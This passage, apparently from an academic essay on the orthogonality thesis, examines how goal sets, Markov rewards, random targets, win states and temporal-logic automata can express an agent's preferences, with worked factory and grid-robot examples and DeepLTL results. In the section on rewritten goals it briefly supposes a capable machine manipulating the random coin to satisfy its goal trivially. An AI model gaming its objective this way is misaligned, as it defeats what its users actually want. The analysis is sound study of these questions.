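- Action 1: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- Action 2: 1 × 0.5 = 0.5
- Action 3: 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6

Action 3 has the highest average, at 600,000 paperclips against 500,000 for each of the others. So a paperclip maximiser, the usual example for the orthogonality thesis, would choose an action that no goal set recommends. The three-door case was less serious because the goal set "A or B" recommends the green door.

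The result holds for a range of values of B, not only when B is worth half as much as C. Let B be worth *b*, with A still at 0 and C at 1. Action 1 is then worth 0.5, action 2 is worth *b*, and action 3 is worth 0.4 + 0.4*b*. Action 3 beats action 1 if 0.4 + 0.4*b* > 0.5, which means *b* > 1/4. It beats action 2 if 0.4 + 0.4*b* > *b*, which means *b* < 2/3. So it is the best action whenever *b* is between 1/4 and 2/3. The result also holds for other probabilities. If action 3 gave C with any probability above 0.3 and up to 0.5, with the probability of A adjusted to match, it would still beat both other actions for some values of *b*, but never for a goal set.

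The number *b* also expresses the manager's attitude to risk. When *b* is 0.5, a certain half million is as good as an even chance of a million or nothing. A cautious manager gives B a higher value and takes the certain half million if *b* is above 2/3. A manager who likes to gamble gives B a lower value and chooses action 1 if *b* is below 1/4. C ranks above A under only two goal sets, "C" (*b* = 0) and "B or C" (*b* = 1). Target states can therefore express only the two ends of this scale, and most attitudes to risk lie between them.

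### Tasks that no reward function can express

Replacing goal sets with numerical values solves the factory problem, but numerical rewards have limits too. The standard kind is a *Markov reward function*, in which the reward for a step depends only on the state before it, the action and the state after it. Abel and colleagues studied whether such functions can express three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible histories. For each type, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

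One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A reward for going north in one cell cannot depend on whether the robot also goes north in the others. Another resembles the logical operation "exclusive or". *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to an environment like this one. A robot starts in the left or right room with equal probability. At each step it presses a red or a blue button and moves to the other room. The task is to use different buttons in the two rooms, so two policies are acceptable (red on the left and blue on the right, or the reverse) and two are unacceptable (always red, or always blue).

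Call the rewards for the red and blue buttons *r* and *b*, with L or R for the room. At every step the robot is equally likely to be in either room, so a policy's value is proportional to the sum of the two rewards that it collects. The acceptable policies together collect

(*r*L + *b*R) + (*b*L + *r*R),

and the unacceptable ones together collect

(*r*L + *r*R) + (*b*L + *b*R).

These are the same four numbers, so the two acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the two unacceptable ones. Target states cannot distinguish the policies either, because every policy moves the robot back and forth between the same two rooms.

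Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of which had four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The paper also provides an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and reports when there is none.

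*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reached a broader conclusion, that Markov rewards cannot express most tasks in three classes. These are tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve an attitude to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. The factory manager's attitude to risk was easy to express because it concerned a single outcome. If paperclips accumulate step by step, a cautious manager's next decision may depend on how many there already are, and a reward for the latest step cannot reflect this unless the state includes the total.

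Subramani and colleagues compared 17 methods of stating an objective. They counted one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table lists the methods from least to most expressive.

| Ways of stating an objective | How many of the 17 | What they can express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards; long-run average reward; a formula of temporal logic, which is true or false of a whole history | 3 | each can express some rankings that the other two cannot |
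| Rewards with a limited memory of past events; a function of the expected return; rewards adjusted for how randomly the agent acts | 3 | each can express everything that Markov rewards can, and more |
| The average of a score given to each whole history | 3 equivalent versions | everything that rewards with memory, long-run averages and temporal logic can, and more |
| A score for the full set of probabilities of different histories | 3 equivalent versions | everything above, and more |
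| Any score for each policy; any ranking of the sets of probabilities (3 equivalent versions) | 4 | everything above, but each can express some rankings that the other cannot |
| Any ranking of policies | 1 | everything |

The proof about temporal logic also applies to goal sets. Suppose three actions lead with certainty to three different histories, and someone prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. A yes-or-no formula must be false of the second history to rank it below the first, but true of it to rank it above the third. The same contradiction arises for a goal set with three final states that the agent reaches equally quickly.

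Another of their examples is wanting an outcome to be at least 50% likely, without caring whether it is more likely than that. An agent with a target state always prefers a higher chance of reaching it, so it cannot have this preference, even when the outcome is a simple yes or no. An average score for whole histories cannot express the preference either, but a function of the expected return can.

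The comparison has two restrictions that matter for orthogonality. First, it covers only stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, and a highly intelligent agent would presumably also use its memory. A method that cannot match another for stationary policies cannot match it for policies with memory either, but a method that can match another for stationary policies may not match it once policies have memory. For example, one method near the top of the ordering ranks policies by how often they are expected to make each transition, giving later transitions less weight. Once policies can use memory, this method can no longer express everything that rewards with memory can, even though those rewards are near the bottom of the ordering. Second, the comparison assumes finitely many states, so it excludes a paperclip count with no upper limit.

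A defender of target states might say that some of these preferences are too strange to matter. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between gambles obey a few axioms of rationality, one can represent them by giving each outcome a number and comparing averages. Subramani and colleagues pointed out that a preference must break one of these axioms if an average score for whole histories cannot express it, at least when the number of possible histories is finite and policies matter only through the histories they produce. They left open whether such preferences are reasonable. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes a related result by Bowling and colleagues, which shows that even if the discount factor can vary from step to step, Markov rewards can represent a preference only if it obeys the same axioms and another one about timing.

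This defence does not apply to the factory example. The manager who chooses action 3 gives each outcome a number and compares averages, as the theorem describes. So the argument for the second view does not depend on irrational preferences, because goal sets also fail to capture some rational ones.

### The range of goals in research and in life

Researchers who build goal-conditioned agents have also remarked on how narrow the agents' goals are. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) surveyed agents that choose their own goals, along with related work, and found four kinds of goal.

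| Kind of goal | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between objectives | the number of an objective on a list | go to the key, not the guitar |
| Target features | the features that the state should have | a block's position, or a picture of the result |
| Yes-or-no problem | a condition, often a sentence | the cylinder is in the drawer |
| Balance of objectives | a weight for each objective | how much exploration should count against the score in a game |

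Only the last kind, a balance of objectives, is graded, because the agent tries to get as much as it can of a weighted mixture. The survey classifies 27 systems, and only Never Give Up and Agent57 used this kind, choosing how to weigh rewards from their environment against rewards for exploring. Of the other 25, 20 used target features, three used yes-or-no problems, and two used numbered skills.

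Colas and colleagues judged that the four kinds cover "only a small fraction" of the types of goal people pursue. They listed several that were missing or barely studied. Some depend on a sequence of events, such as jumping twice. Others concern the agent's own knowledge, as when someone learns about knitting to make a friend a pullover. Others involve maximizing one thing within a limit on another, such as walking as fast as possible without using too much power.

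Since the start of the decade, researchers have written down a wider range of goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom. They collected 98 games, many of which involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, and translated each by hand into a short program that scores a record of play. The programs can specify the order of events and give credit for partial success. The programs shared many parts, but half of the 126 kinds of structure the researchers counted appeared only once. The researchers also built a model that invents new games. When these were close in type to the human games, 100 human judges rated the two groups about the same on measures such as fun and creativity.

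The study is good evidence that people can easily invent graded goals, such as a child trying to stack as many blocks as possible, which is one of its opening examples. It is weaker evidence about how common such goals are, because the participants had to invent games with scores. The model creates goals but does not play the games, so it is not an example of an agent that can pursue them all.

Some recent work with learning agents uses graded objectives. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), the reward for a task may be either a yes or no for the whole attempt or a count of how many times the agent has met the specification. Counting turns "do this" into "do this as often as possible", which is much closer to the paperclip maximiser. Abel and Ho list eleven ways of expressing goals and rate eight as more expressive than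 Markov rewards, including goals that involve attitudes to risk and goals of doing well enough. Goals written in first-order logic, such as a condition on how blocks should be stacked, are not among the eight.

### What the missing goals mean for the thesis

The obvious reply to the second view is Yudkowsky's point about AIXI-tl, that a goal one design cannot accept does not count against the thesis if another design can accept it. A program that multiplies the probabilities by 0, 0.5 and 1 and picks the action with the largest total will choose action 3, and it is hardly more complicated than one that adds up the probabilities in a goal set. None of the expressivity results identifies a goal that no capable agent could have.

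Skills learned from target states may even be useful for graded goals. In the factory, the value of an action equals (1 − *b*) times its probability of C plus *b* times its probability of "B or C". With *b* at 0.5, action 3 is worth half of 0.4 plus half of 0.8, which again gives 0.6. An agent that can estimate these two probabilities therefore has the information it needs to choose as a maximiser would, and lacks only a way to be given the graded goal. This works for a single decision but can fail over many steps, because the estimate for each goal set assumes that the agent will keep pursuing that set afterwards.

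The missing goals weaken the argument from goal-conditioned agents to the thesis, because the argument's fourth premise relies on the variety of goals in the experiments. If all of those goals have only two grades, the experiments show only that agents can capably pursue two-grade goals, however many of those there are. A sceptic who favours what Armstrong called incompleteness could accept every experiment with target states and still hold that highly intelligent agents can pursue any target state but cannot have a goal that is never satisfied, such as more paperclips. Agents such as Agent57 are only a partial answer to this sceptic, because their graded goals are all mixtures of a few fixed rewards.

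Getting from target states to the full thesis therefore requires the further assumption that an agent's intelligence does not limit how many grades its goal can have. This is plausible, at least for simple choices, because the value of action 3 is easy to calculate. But that support, like Armstrong's arguments, comes from reasoning about how agents could be designed, and does not depend on anyone having trained a robot to reach a target.

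## The case that any preference can be rewritten as a target state

In the factory example, no goal set recommended action 3, but the goal sets could refer only to the three outcomes. On the third view of the disputed premise, a richer description of the state solves this problem. A user can turn a graded preference into a yes-or-no target by adding a random number or the full history so far to the state, or by making every attempt end in a win or a loss.

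### Aiming for a random target

Someone who maximises expected utility makes the same choices as someone who tries to match a randomly drawn benchmark, as Castagnoli and Li Calzi showed in *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996). Their method starts with a utility function U that gives each prize a number. If these numbers have an upper and a lower limit, one can rescale them so that the worst prize gets 0 and the best gets 1. One can then choose a random benchmark so that U(x) is the probability that prize x is at least as good as the benchmark. Suppose a gamble pays prize x with probability p(x), and the benchmark is independent of the gamble. The chance that the gamble matches or beats the benchmark is

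Σ p(x) U(x),

which is also the gamble's expected utility.

In the factory, making no paperclips (A) is worth 0, making half a million (B) is worth 0.5, and making a million (C) is worth 1. The manager chooses an action and then tosses a fair coin. Only C counts as success if the coin lands heads, but either B or C does if it lands tails.

| | Chance of success if heads | Chance of success if tails | Overall chance |
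|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Action 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The overall chances of success equal the expected values, so a manager who only wants to succeed will choose action 3. If B has some other value *b*, the coin should land tails with probability *b*. Once the state includes the coin, there are six states, and the goal is a single goal set containing C with heads, C with tails and B with tails.

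The manager must not see the coin before acting. Otherwise, the best choice would be action 1 after heads and action 2 after tails. The manager would then succeed 75% of the time but make only 500,000 paperclips on average, compared with 600,000 from action 3.

A random target also helps the user who doesn't know how much wire the world contains. The user can set the target to a random whole number from one to eleven million, rather than fixing it at eleven million, which no plan could reach. A plan that makes *n* paperclips then has *n* chances in eleven million of success. Every extra paperclip improves the odds, so the machine has a reason to build the press.

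Castagnoli and Li Calzi used benchmarks to explain attitudes to risk. A cautious person acts as if low benchmarks are the most likely, so they prefer a safe, modest prize. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggested that the benchmark might stand for what the person could get by walking away, a minimum the person isn't sure of, or what someone in that position can fairly expect. They found none of these readings completely convincing.

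In *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extended the result to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which the probabilities are the person's own judgements. They proved that if someone's choices obey Savage's axioms, nobody can tell from those choices whether the person is maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. One of their examples is a firm that wants to satisfy its customers but isn't sure what they require.

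### Ending every attempt in a win or a loss

A random target concerns a single outcome, whereas rewards are added up over many steps. One can turn that sum into a target by treating the discount factor γ as the chance that the process continues after each step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes the standard result that a discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total when the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Other patterns of discounting have similar explanations. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows that uncertainty about the rate at which a process ends produces hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's value falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows.

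The construction has three steps.

1. Rescale the rewards so that they all lie between 0 and 1.
2. At each step, let the process continue with probability γ and end with probability 1 − γ.
3. If it ends at a step with reward r, move to a permanent "win" state with probability r, and to a permanent "loss" state otherwise.

The process is still running at step t with probability γᵗ. Because the ending does not depend on what the agent does, the average reward at that step is the same as in the original environment, E[rₜ]. The chance that the process ends in a win at exactly step t is therefore γᵗ(1 − γ)E[rₜ]. Adding up the steps gives

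P(win) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ E[rₜ].

The sum is the expected return, and 1 − γ is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest return also has the best chance of reaching the win state. If attempts in the original environment can stop early, the designer has to treat them as continuing forever with a reward of 0 before rescaling, because otherwise the rescaling could change which policy is best.

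Suppose the robot on the 25-cell floor receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends in (1,1), 1 for each step in (3,4) and nothing elsewhere, and γ is 0.9. If it waits in (1,1) forever, its return is 5 and its chance of winning is 0.5. The table shows its chances of winning if it walks to (3,4) and stays there.

| When the process ends | Probability | Chance of a win at that point | Contribution |
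|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0, in (1,1) | 0.100 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| Steps 1 to 4, on the way | 0.310 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 5 or later, in (3,4) | 0.590 | 1 | 0.590 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.640 |

The return for walking is about 6.40, and a tenth of that is 0.640, as the formula predicts. A robot whose only goal is to win will walk.

This works only if the agent does not discount the win as well. When attempts can end early, an agent that maximises its discounted return may prefer an early success to a more likely one, as *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. Setting γ to 1 prevents this. If the robot instead applies its usual discount factor of 0.9 to the win, it behaves as if the original factor were 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting is then worth 0.263 and walking 0.234, so the robot stays where it is.

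Some current training methods define success as reaching a particular state. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats a language model's correct answer as a permanent success state. It shows that if the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the chance of a correct answer, with minimising the length of the response as a second priority. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) recasts a discounted problem as reaching a set of states before a random deadline.

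### Counting the whole history as the state

The previous section included tasks that no Markov reward function can express, so the win state cannot express them either. One was to press different buttons in the left and right rooms. The robot moves to the other room after each press, so its first two presses show whether it has done the task. If the state includes a record of past presses, the user can count a state as a success when the first two presses differ. Both acceptable policies always reach such a state, and neither unacceptable policy ever does.

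The same method works for any yes-or-no condition on what has happened. For example, "turn on the lamp and then go to (3,4)" defines a set of goal states once the state records the order of events. The method extends to graded preferences by adding a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If each complete history has a score between 0 and 1, a history can count as a success when its score is at least as high as the random number. The chance of success then equals the average score.

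This covers much of the ordering that Subramani and colleagues worked out, but it leaves out the preference for an outcome to be at least 50% likely, with no preference for making it likelier.

A defender could add the agent's own program to the state, so that a state counts as a success only if the program makes the outcome likely enough. The goal would then be partly about how the agent works. In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky set aside some goals of this sort, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips. His thesis covers goals about results, not goals that require a particular way of thinking.

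### Why the rewritten goals are different in practice

All three constructions change either the environment or the description of the state, and a capable agent might exploit the change. If the factory's manager is a machine that can control the coin, it can make the coin land tails, choose action 2 and succeed every time with half a million paperclips. A machine that wanted paperclips would ignore the coin and choose action 3. Bordley and LiCalzi's result assumes that the target is independent of the outcomes, and the win state requires an ending that the agent cannot influence. These conditions are easy to meet for a robot on a small floor but harder to meet for the highly intelligent agents that the orthogonality thesis is about.

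The coin could exist only in the machine's calculations, where nothing in the world can affect it. The machine would then multiply the probability of each outcome by a fixed weight and add the results, which is the ordinary calculation of expected utility. In that case, "target" is another name for a graded goal. Bordley and LiCalzi regarded the choice between targets and utilities as a matter of convenience.

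#### Goals without an upper limit

A probability cannot exceed 1, so none of these methods can represent a value that grows without limit. The user could replace the number of paperclips, *n*, with *n*/(*n* + 1,000,000), which increases with *n* but never reaches 1. This changes which risks the machine will take. A guaranteed million paperclips is now worth 0.5, so the machine will choose it over any gamble with more than a 50% chance of yielding no paperclips, however large the prize. A machine that values each paperclip equally would choose a 1% chance of 200 million over the guaranteed million.

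Unlimited utility causes trouble for standard decision theory as well. Castagnoli and Li Calzi pointed out that it allows gambles with infinite expected utility, which leaves some preferences undefined, though they thought any realistic set of prizes could be treated as limited. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) presents a more general difficulty. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent that takes every computable hypothesis about its environment seriously has undefined expected utility if its utility has no limit. De Blanc called one of these assumptions possibly "not-so-plausible". It is therefore unclear whether any agent could pursue unlimited goals consistently, which weakens the objection that target states cannot express them.

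#### Agents that have learned only the original states

The existing experiments give little evidence about the rewritten goals. A policy trained on the 25-cell floor takes a cell and a lamp setting as input. It has no input for a coin, a win or a history, so the designer would have to change the network and retrain it.

Using a win state as the goal makes the environment depend on the owner's preferences, because the reward function determines the chance of winning in each state. If the owner wants to reward (2,5) instead of (3,4), the goal is still "win", but the environment has to change. A new preference would then require new training, so the argument from these agents to the orthogonality thesis would lose its first premise, that the trained policy stays the same when the goal changes.

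Random targets are closer to what existing agents can handle, because each possible target is an ordinary goal set. But the agent has to act without knowing which target will apply, and an agent that has always known its goal has never practiced this.

Learning would also be slower. With the original rewards, the robot needs to try each plan only once to learn that walking to (3,4) beats waiting. If it sees only wins and losses, it needs roughly a hundred attempts at each plan to distinguish a 64% chance of winning from a 50% chance with reasonable confidence. Hindsight relabeling does not help much, because relabeling a lost attempt produces an example of how to lose.

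Treating complete histories as states makes the problem worse. The floor has 50 states, but ten actions from a known start can produce 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) different histories, and 20 actions can produce about 95 trillion. An agent almost never sees the same history twice. Subramani and colleagues noted that arbitrary scores for whole histories are generally intractable to optimise, and concluded that none of the methods they compared is both the most expressive and easy to use with current techniques.

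### If every behaviour achieves some goal

Allowing histories to count as states also creates a philosophical problem, because any policy can then be described as pursuing a target state. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* shows that any policy is the best one for some utility function. That function gives 1 point for each action the policy would take after the history so far, and 0 for any other action, so the policy earns every available point. The target state is then a history that contains only those actions.

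Shah was responding to the idea that a very intelligent AI must pursue goals because its choices will satisfy the axioms of expected utility. In a world without chance, he noted, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, and an observer can always supply one by ranking the history the agent chose above the others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argued against Shah's conclusion.

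If an agent's goal can be to do exactly what it did, competence becomes meaningless, which is a problem for the orthogonality thesis. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a humanoid controlled by a shallow network fell over. If its goal was to make exactly the movements it made, it succeeded perfectly. Every agent would be equally good at its own goal, and there would be no separate scale of intelligence to compare with the goals. The experiments would then support the thesis only trivially, by showing that every agent does what it does.

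A small example shows how little goals about histories restrict behaviour. Suppose one of the robot's five possible first actions drops it into a pit, where it can still take all five actions but none of them changes anything. The other four lead to a floor where it can finish in any of 50 states. If each of the 51 possible final states gets a random score, the pit has the highest score about 2% of the time, so a capable robot will usually avoid it. If each complete sequence of actions gets a random score instead, falling is the best first action 20% of the time, exactly as often as any other action, because a fifth of the sequences begin with the fall.

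### Simple goals and achievable goals

The natural reply is that a description of an agent's goal should be shorter than a list of everything it does. On the robot's floor, listing one of five actions for each of the 50 states takes about 116 bits, while naming one of the 25 cells takes about five. Given a planning procedure that works for all goals, a robot that heads for (3,4) from everywhere can be described briefly by its goal. If a robot picks its action in each state arbitrarily, its supposed goal has to contain the whole list, so describing the goal is no shorter than listing the actions.

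*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It compares the explanation that a system is a device following a rule from inputs to outputs with the explanation that it is an agent pursuing a goal. Simpler explanations can start with a higher probability, and Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities as the system acts. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that chose AlphaGo's Go moves is a long list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description of its behaviour.

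They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with balloons of four colours. The agent explanation allowed four goals, one for each balloon. The device explanation allowed about 10¹⁴ rules, each of which chose the next move based on the last move and the type of cell in front. Some paths fitted the device explanation better, and others fitted the agent explanation better. A system could switch to another balloon and still count as an agent if it did so rarely.

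The result depends partly on how one measures simplicity. Orseau and colleagues noted that almost everything may look like an agent if the planning procedure doesn't count toward the complexity of the agent explanation, and they suggested penalizing complicated goals more heavily. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by David Abel and colleagues (2025), argued more generally that any measurement of agency depends on a chosen frame of reference. Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity also does not reveal what an agent wants if nobody knows how rational the agent is. This limitation matters less for goal-conditioned agents, because the user supplies the goal and can check whether the agent achieves it.

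A goal can also be easy to state but intractable. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making a hash (a scrambled numerical summary of data) of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. Nobody could work out how to pursue this goal even for an enormous payment, so, like an impossible goal, it is not a counterexample to the thesis. The contrived goals in Shah's argument have the opposite problem. Any agent achieves its own goal without effort, but describing an arbitrary one can take an enormous list.

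Random targets and win states pass both tests when the original preference does. A random paperclip target needs only an upper limit and a rule for drawing a number, and the win state adds little to the reward function. Histories pass when the goal depends on only a few facts about the past, because a small automaton can often track those facts without storing the rest of the history.

The third view is therefore right that yes-or-no targets can represent a very wide range of preferences, provided they are bounded and obey the usual axioms. But this result about notation doesn't support the disputed premise, which concerns the goals that trained agents have pursued. Supporting that premise would require training an agent on the richer states and showing that it can switch between the new goals without retraining.

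## Goals about sequences and repetition

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of a corridor with a blue cell at the left end and a green cell at the right end, and its user wants it to visit blue and then green. The robot has to walk left and then back right through the same cells. In each of those cells, the correct move depends on whether the robot has already visited blue, which can't be determined from its position alone. "Blue, then green" is a *temporally extended goal*, meaning that whether it is achieved depends on a sequence of states rather than a single state. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) write in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that target states are "necessarily limited to non-temporal tasks".

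In principle, adding a record of the past to the state solves the problem, but a designer who doesn't yet know the goal can't tell which parts of the past to record. Researchers have therefore given each goal its own small memory. These agents can switch between goals about the past without retraining. This is the kind of evidence that was missing from the argument that preferences can be rewritten as target states.

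### Linear temporal logic

Much of this work writes goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes LTL's popularity to the wide range of goals it can express. LTL uses *atomic propositions*, which are basic facts such as "the robot is in a blue cell". A *labelling function* lists the propositions that are true in a given state. A formula combines propositions using "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time.

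| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| next *p* | *p* is true at the next step |
| *p* until *q* | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every step before that |
| eventually *p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
| always *p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define "eventually" and "always". "Eventually *p*" means "true until *p*", where "true" is a condition that always holds, and "always *p*" means "not eventually not *p*".

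The order of the operators matters. "Eventually always green" requires the robot to enter green at some point and never leave. "Always eventually green" lets it leave as often as it likes, provided that it always comes back. The goal "blue, then green, never touching yellow before that" becomes

(not yellow) until (blue and ((not yellow) until green)).

The inner part starts to apply when the robot reaches blue, and it forbids yellow until the robot reaches green.

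### From a formula to a target state

A program can translate this formula into an *automaton*, a machine that has a fixed number of internal states and changes state according to the labels it receives. If each cell has at most one colour, four automaton states are enough.

| Automaton state | On blue | On green | On yellow | On any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | blue done | start | failed | start |
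| blue done | blue done | finished | failed | blue done |
| finished | finished | finished | finished | finished |
| failed | failed | failed | failed | failed |

On a grid of 100 cells, there are 4 × 100 = 400 joint states, each pairing a cell with an automaton state. The goal is to reach any of the 100 joint states in which the automaton has finished, so it is an ordinary target-state goal in a larger state space. A policy that takes the joint state as input can move the agent left through the corridor when the automaton is in "start" and right when it is in "blue done". The software only has to update the automaton after each step, so it never has to list all 400 joint states.

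Another method rewrites the formula as the robot makes progress. The formula above shrinks to "(not yellow) until green" once the robot reaches blue, and to "true" once it reaches green. LTL2Action (2021) gives the policy the remaining formula at each step and rewards the policy when the formula becomes "true".

Joint states also help the robot plan. Suppose one blue cell is two steps from the robot and 12 from green, and another is five steps from the robot and three from green. A robot that treats "reach blue" as a separate target goes to the nearer blue cell and needs 14 steps in total, while one that plans over joint states needs eight. Researchers call the first robot's behaviour *myopic*.

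### Goals that are never finished

The goal "visit blue and green again and again", written in linear temporal logic (LTL) as "(always eventually blue) and (always eventually green)", has no final target. No finite history settles whether a robot will meet this goal, because it might stop after a thousand rounds or start after having done nothing. Treating the whole history as the state therefore does not help, since no finite history counts as a success.

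Rewriting the formula fails for the same reason. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) explains that "always eventually red" leaves the same obligation after each visit to red as before it. The paper's method adds a second formula, "eventually red", which covers only the current round. Each time this second formula becomes true, the program records a success and resets it.

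The usual solution is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an endless sequence if reading it takes the automaton through an accepting state infinitely often. For blue and green, three states are enough: "waiting for blue", "waiting for green" and "round complete". Only the last is accepting. After a complete round, the automaton goes back to "waiting for blue", or straight to "waiting for green" if the robot's next cell is blue. The goal is then to reach "round complete" infinitely often.

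One of Bostrom's examples, a machine that calculates the digits of pi forever, has a recurrence goal because it must always eventually write another correct digit. Recurrence goals therefore cover part of what target states leave out, without grading outcomes.

#### Rewards for endless rounds

The designer can reward the agent each time it completes a round, but ordinary discounting may then favour the wrong policy. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) gives an example with two actions. The first always leads to a cycle that completes a round every two steps. The second has a 99% chance of leading to a cycle that completes a round at every step and a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first action is worth about 5.3 and the second is worth 9.9, so the agent chooses the second despite its 1% risk of failure.

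*Eventual discounting* avoids this by applying the discount only when the agent completes a round, however long the round takes. The first action is then worth 9 and the second 8.91. Under this scheme, a robot that completes *n* rounds and stops earns

γ + γ² + … + γⁿ,

which is proportional to 1 − γⁿ. That is also its chance of reaching a permanent "win" state if each completed round ends the process in a win with probability 1 − γ. A random ending can therefore turn even a never-finished goal into a target, but only approximately. With γ at 0.99, a robot that stops after 20 rounds has an 18% chance of winning, one that stops after 500 has a 99.3% chance, and one that never stops is certain to win. The last two are almost indistinguishable, although only the robot that never stops achieves the goal.

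Jackermeier and Abate extend a bound on this error to agents with many goals. Compared with the best possible policy, the policy that earns the most reward can lose at most

2 ln(1/γ) × O

in its probability of achieving the goal, where O is the largest average number of rounds that any policy completes in attempts that eventually fail. If O is 5 and γ is 0.99, the loss is at most about 10 percentage points. If some policy could complete 500 rounds before failing, the bound would exceed 100% and provide no information, so γ would have to be much closer to 1.

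Learning such goals from experience also has a basic limit. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Yang, Littman and Carbin that a learner can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for an LTL goal, with high probability and a limited amount of experience, only if a finite number of steps can settle whether the goal is met. For example, suppose each round has a one-in-a-million chance of trapping the robot permanently. The robot's chance of continuing forever is zero, but it has about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 rounds without any sign of the problem. This limits what training can guarantee, but it doesn't rule out the existence of agents with such goals.

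### DeepLTL

The DeepLTL agent can use a single trained policy to pursue formulas it has never seen, including ones about endless repetition. It trains on *reach-avoid sequences* instead of formulas. These are lists of things to reach in order, each with things to avoid in the meantime. For the example formula, the sequence is "reach blue while avoiding yellow, then reach green while avoiding yellow".

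1. At the start of each training attempt, the program draws a random reach-avoid sequence. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing it, −1 for touching something it should currently avoid, and 0 otherwise. The sequences start short and simple and become harder as the agent improves.
2. Alongside the policy, the agent learns a value function, which estimates how well it can expect to do on a given sequence from its current position.
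3. When a user supplies a formula, the program builds the matching Büchi automaton and searches it for every path that leads to a loop through an accepting state.
4. It turns each path into a reach-avoid sequence, repeating the loop a fixed number of times, because the network cannot take an endless list.
5. The agent follows the sequence with the highest estimated value until the automaton changes state, and then chooses again.

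The last step lets the agent avoid routes that are likely to fail. In one test, the agent had to reach green or yellow without touching blue first, and reach magenta at some point. The arrangement of the zones made green a dangerous choice. DeepLTL usually chose yellow and succeeded 79.6% of the time. GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that plans a route through the automaton without accounting for what the agent must avoid, succeeded 9.2% of the time. LTL2Action, which takes the whole formula as input but does not plan a route through an automaton, succeeded 50.2% of the time.

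Jackermeier and Abate compared the three methods in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid in which 12 letters each appear twice. In ZoneEnv, a robot steers and accelerates among eight round zones in four colours, which it detects with distance sensors. FlatWorld is a plane with overlapping coloured regions, so several propositions can be true at once. Each agent trained for 15 million steps per environment. The table shows the range of average success rates on complex goals that the agents could finish.

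| Environment | Number of goals | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | LTL2Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 5 | 97–100% | 82–100% | 41–79% |
| ZoneEnv | 6 | 90–98% | 85–89% | 14–93% |
| FlatWorld | 5 | 86–100% | 0–82% | 7–100% |

DeepLTL was also faster in most cases. In ZoneEnv, its successful attempts averaged 106 to 303 steps, depending on the goal, compared with 137 to 452 for GCRL-LTL.

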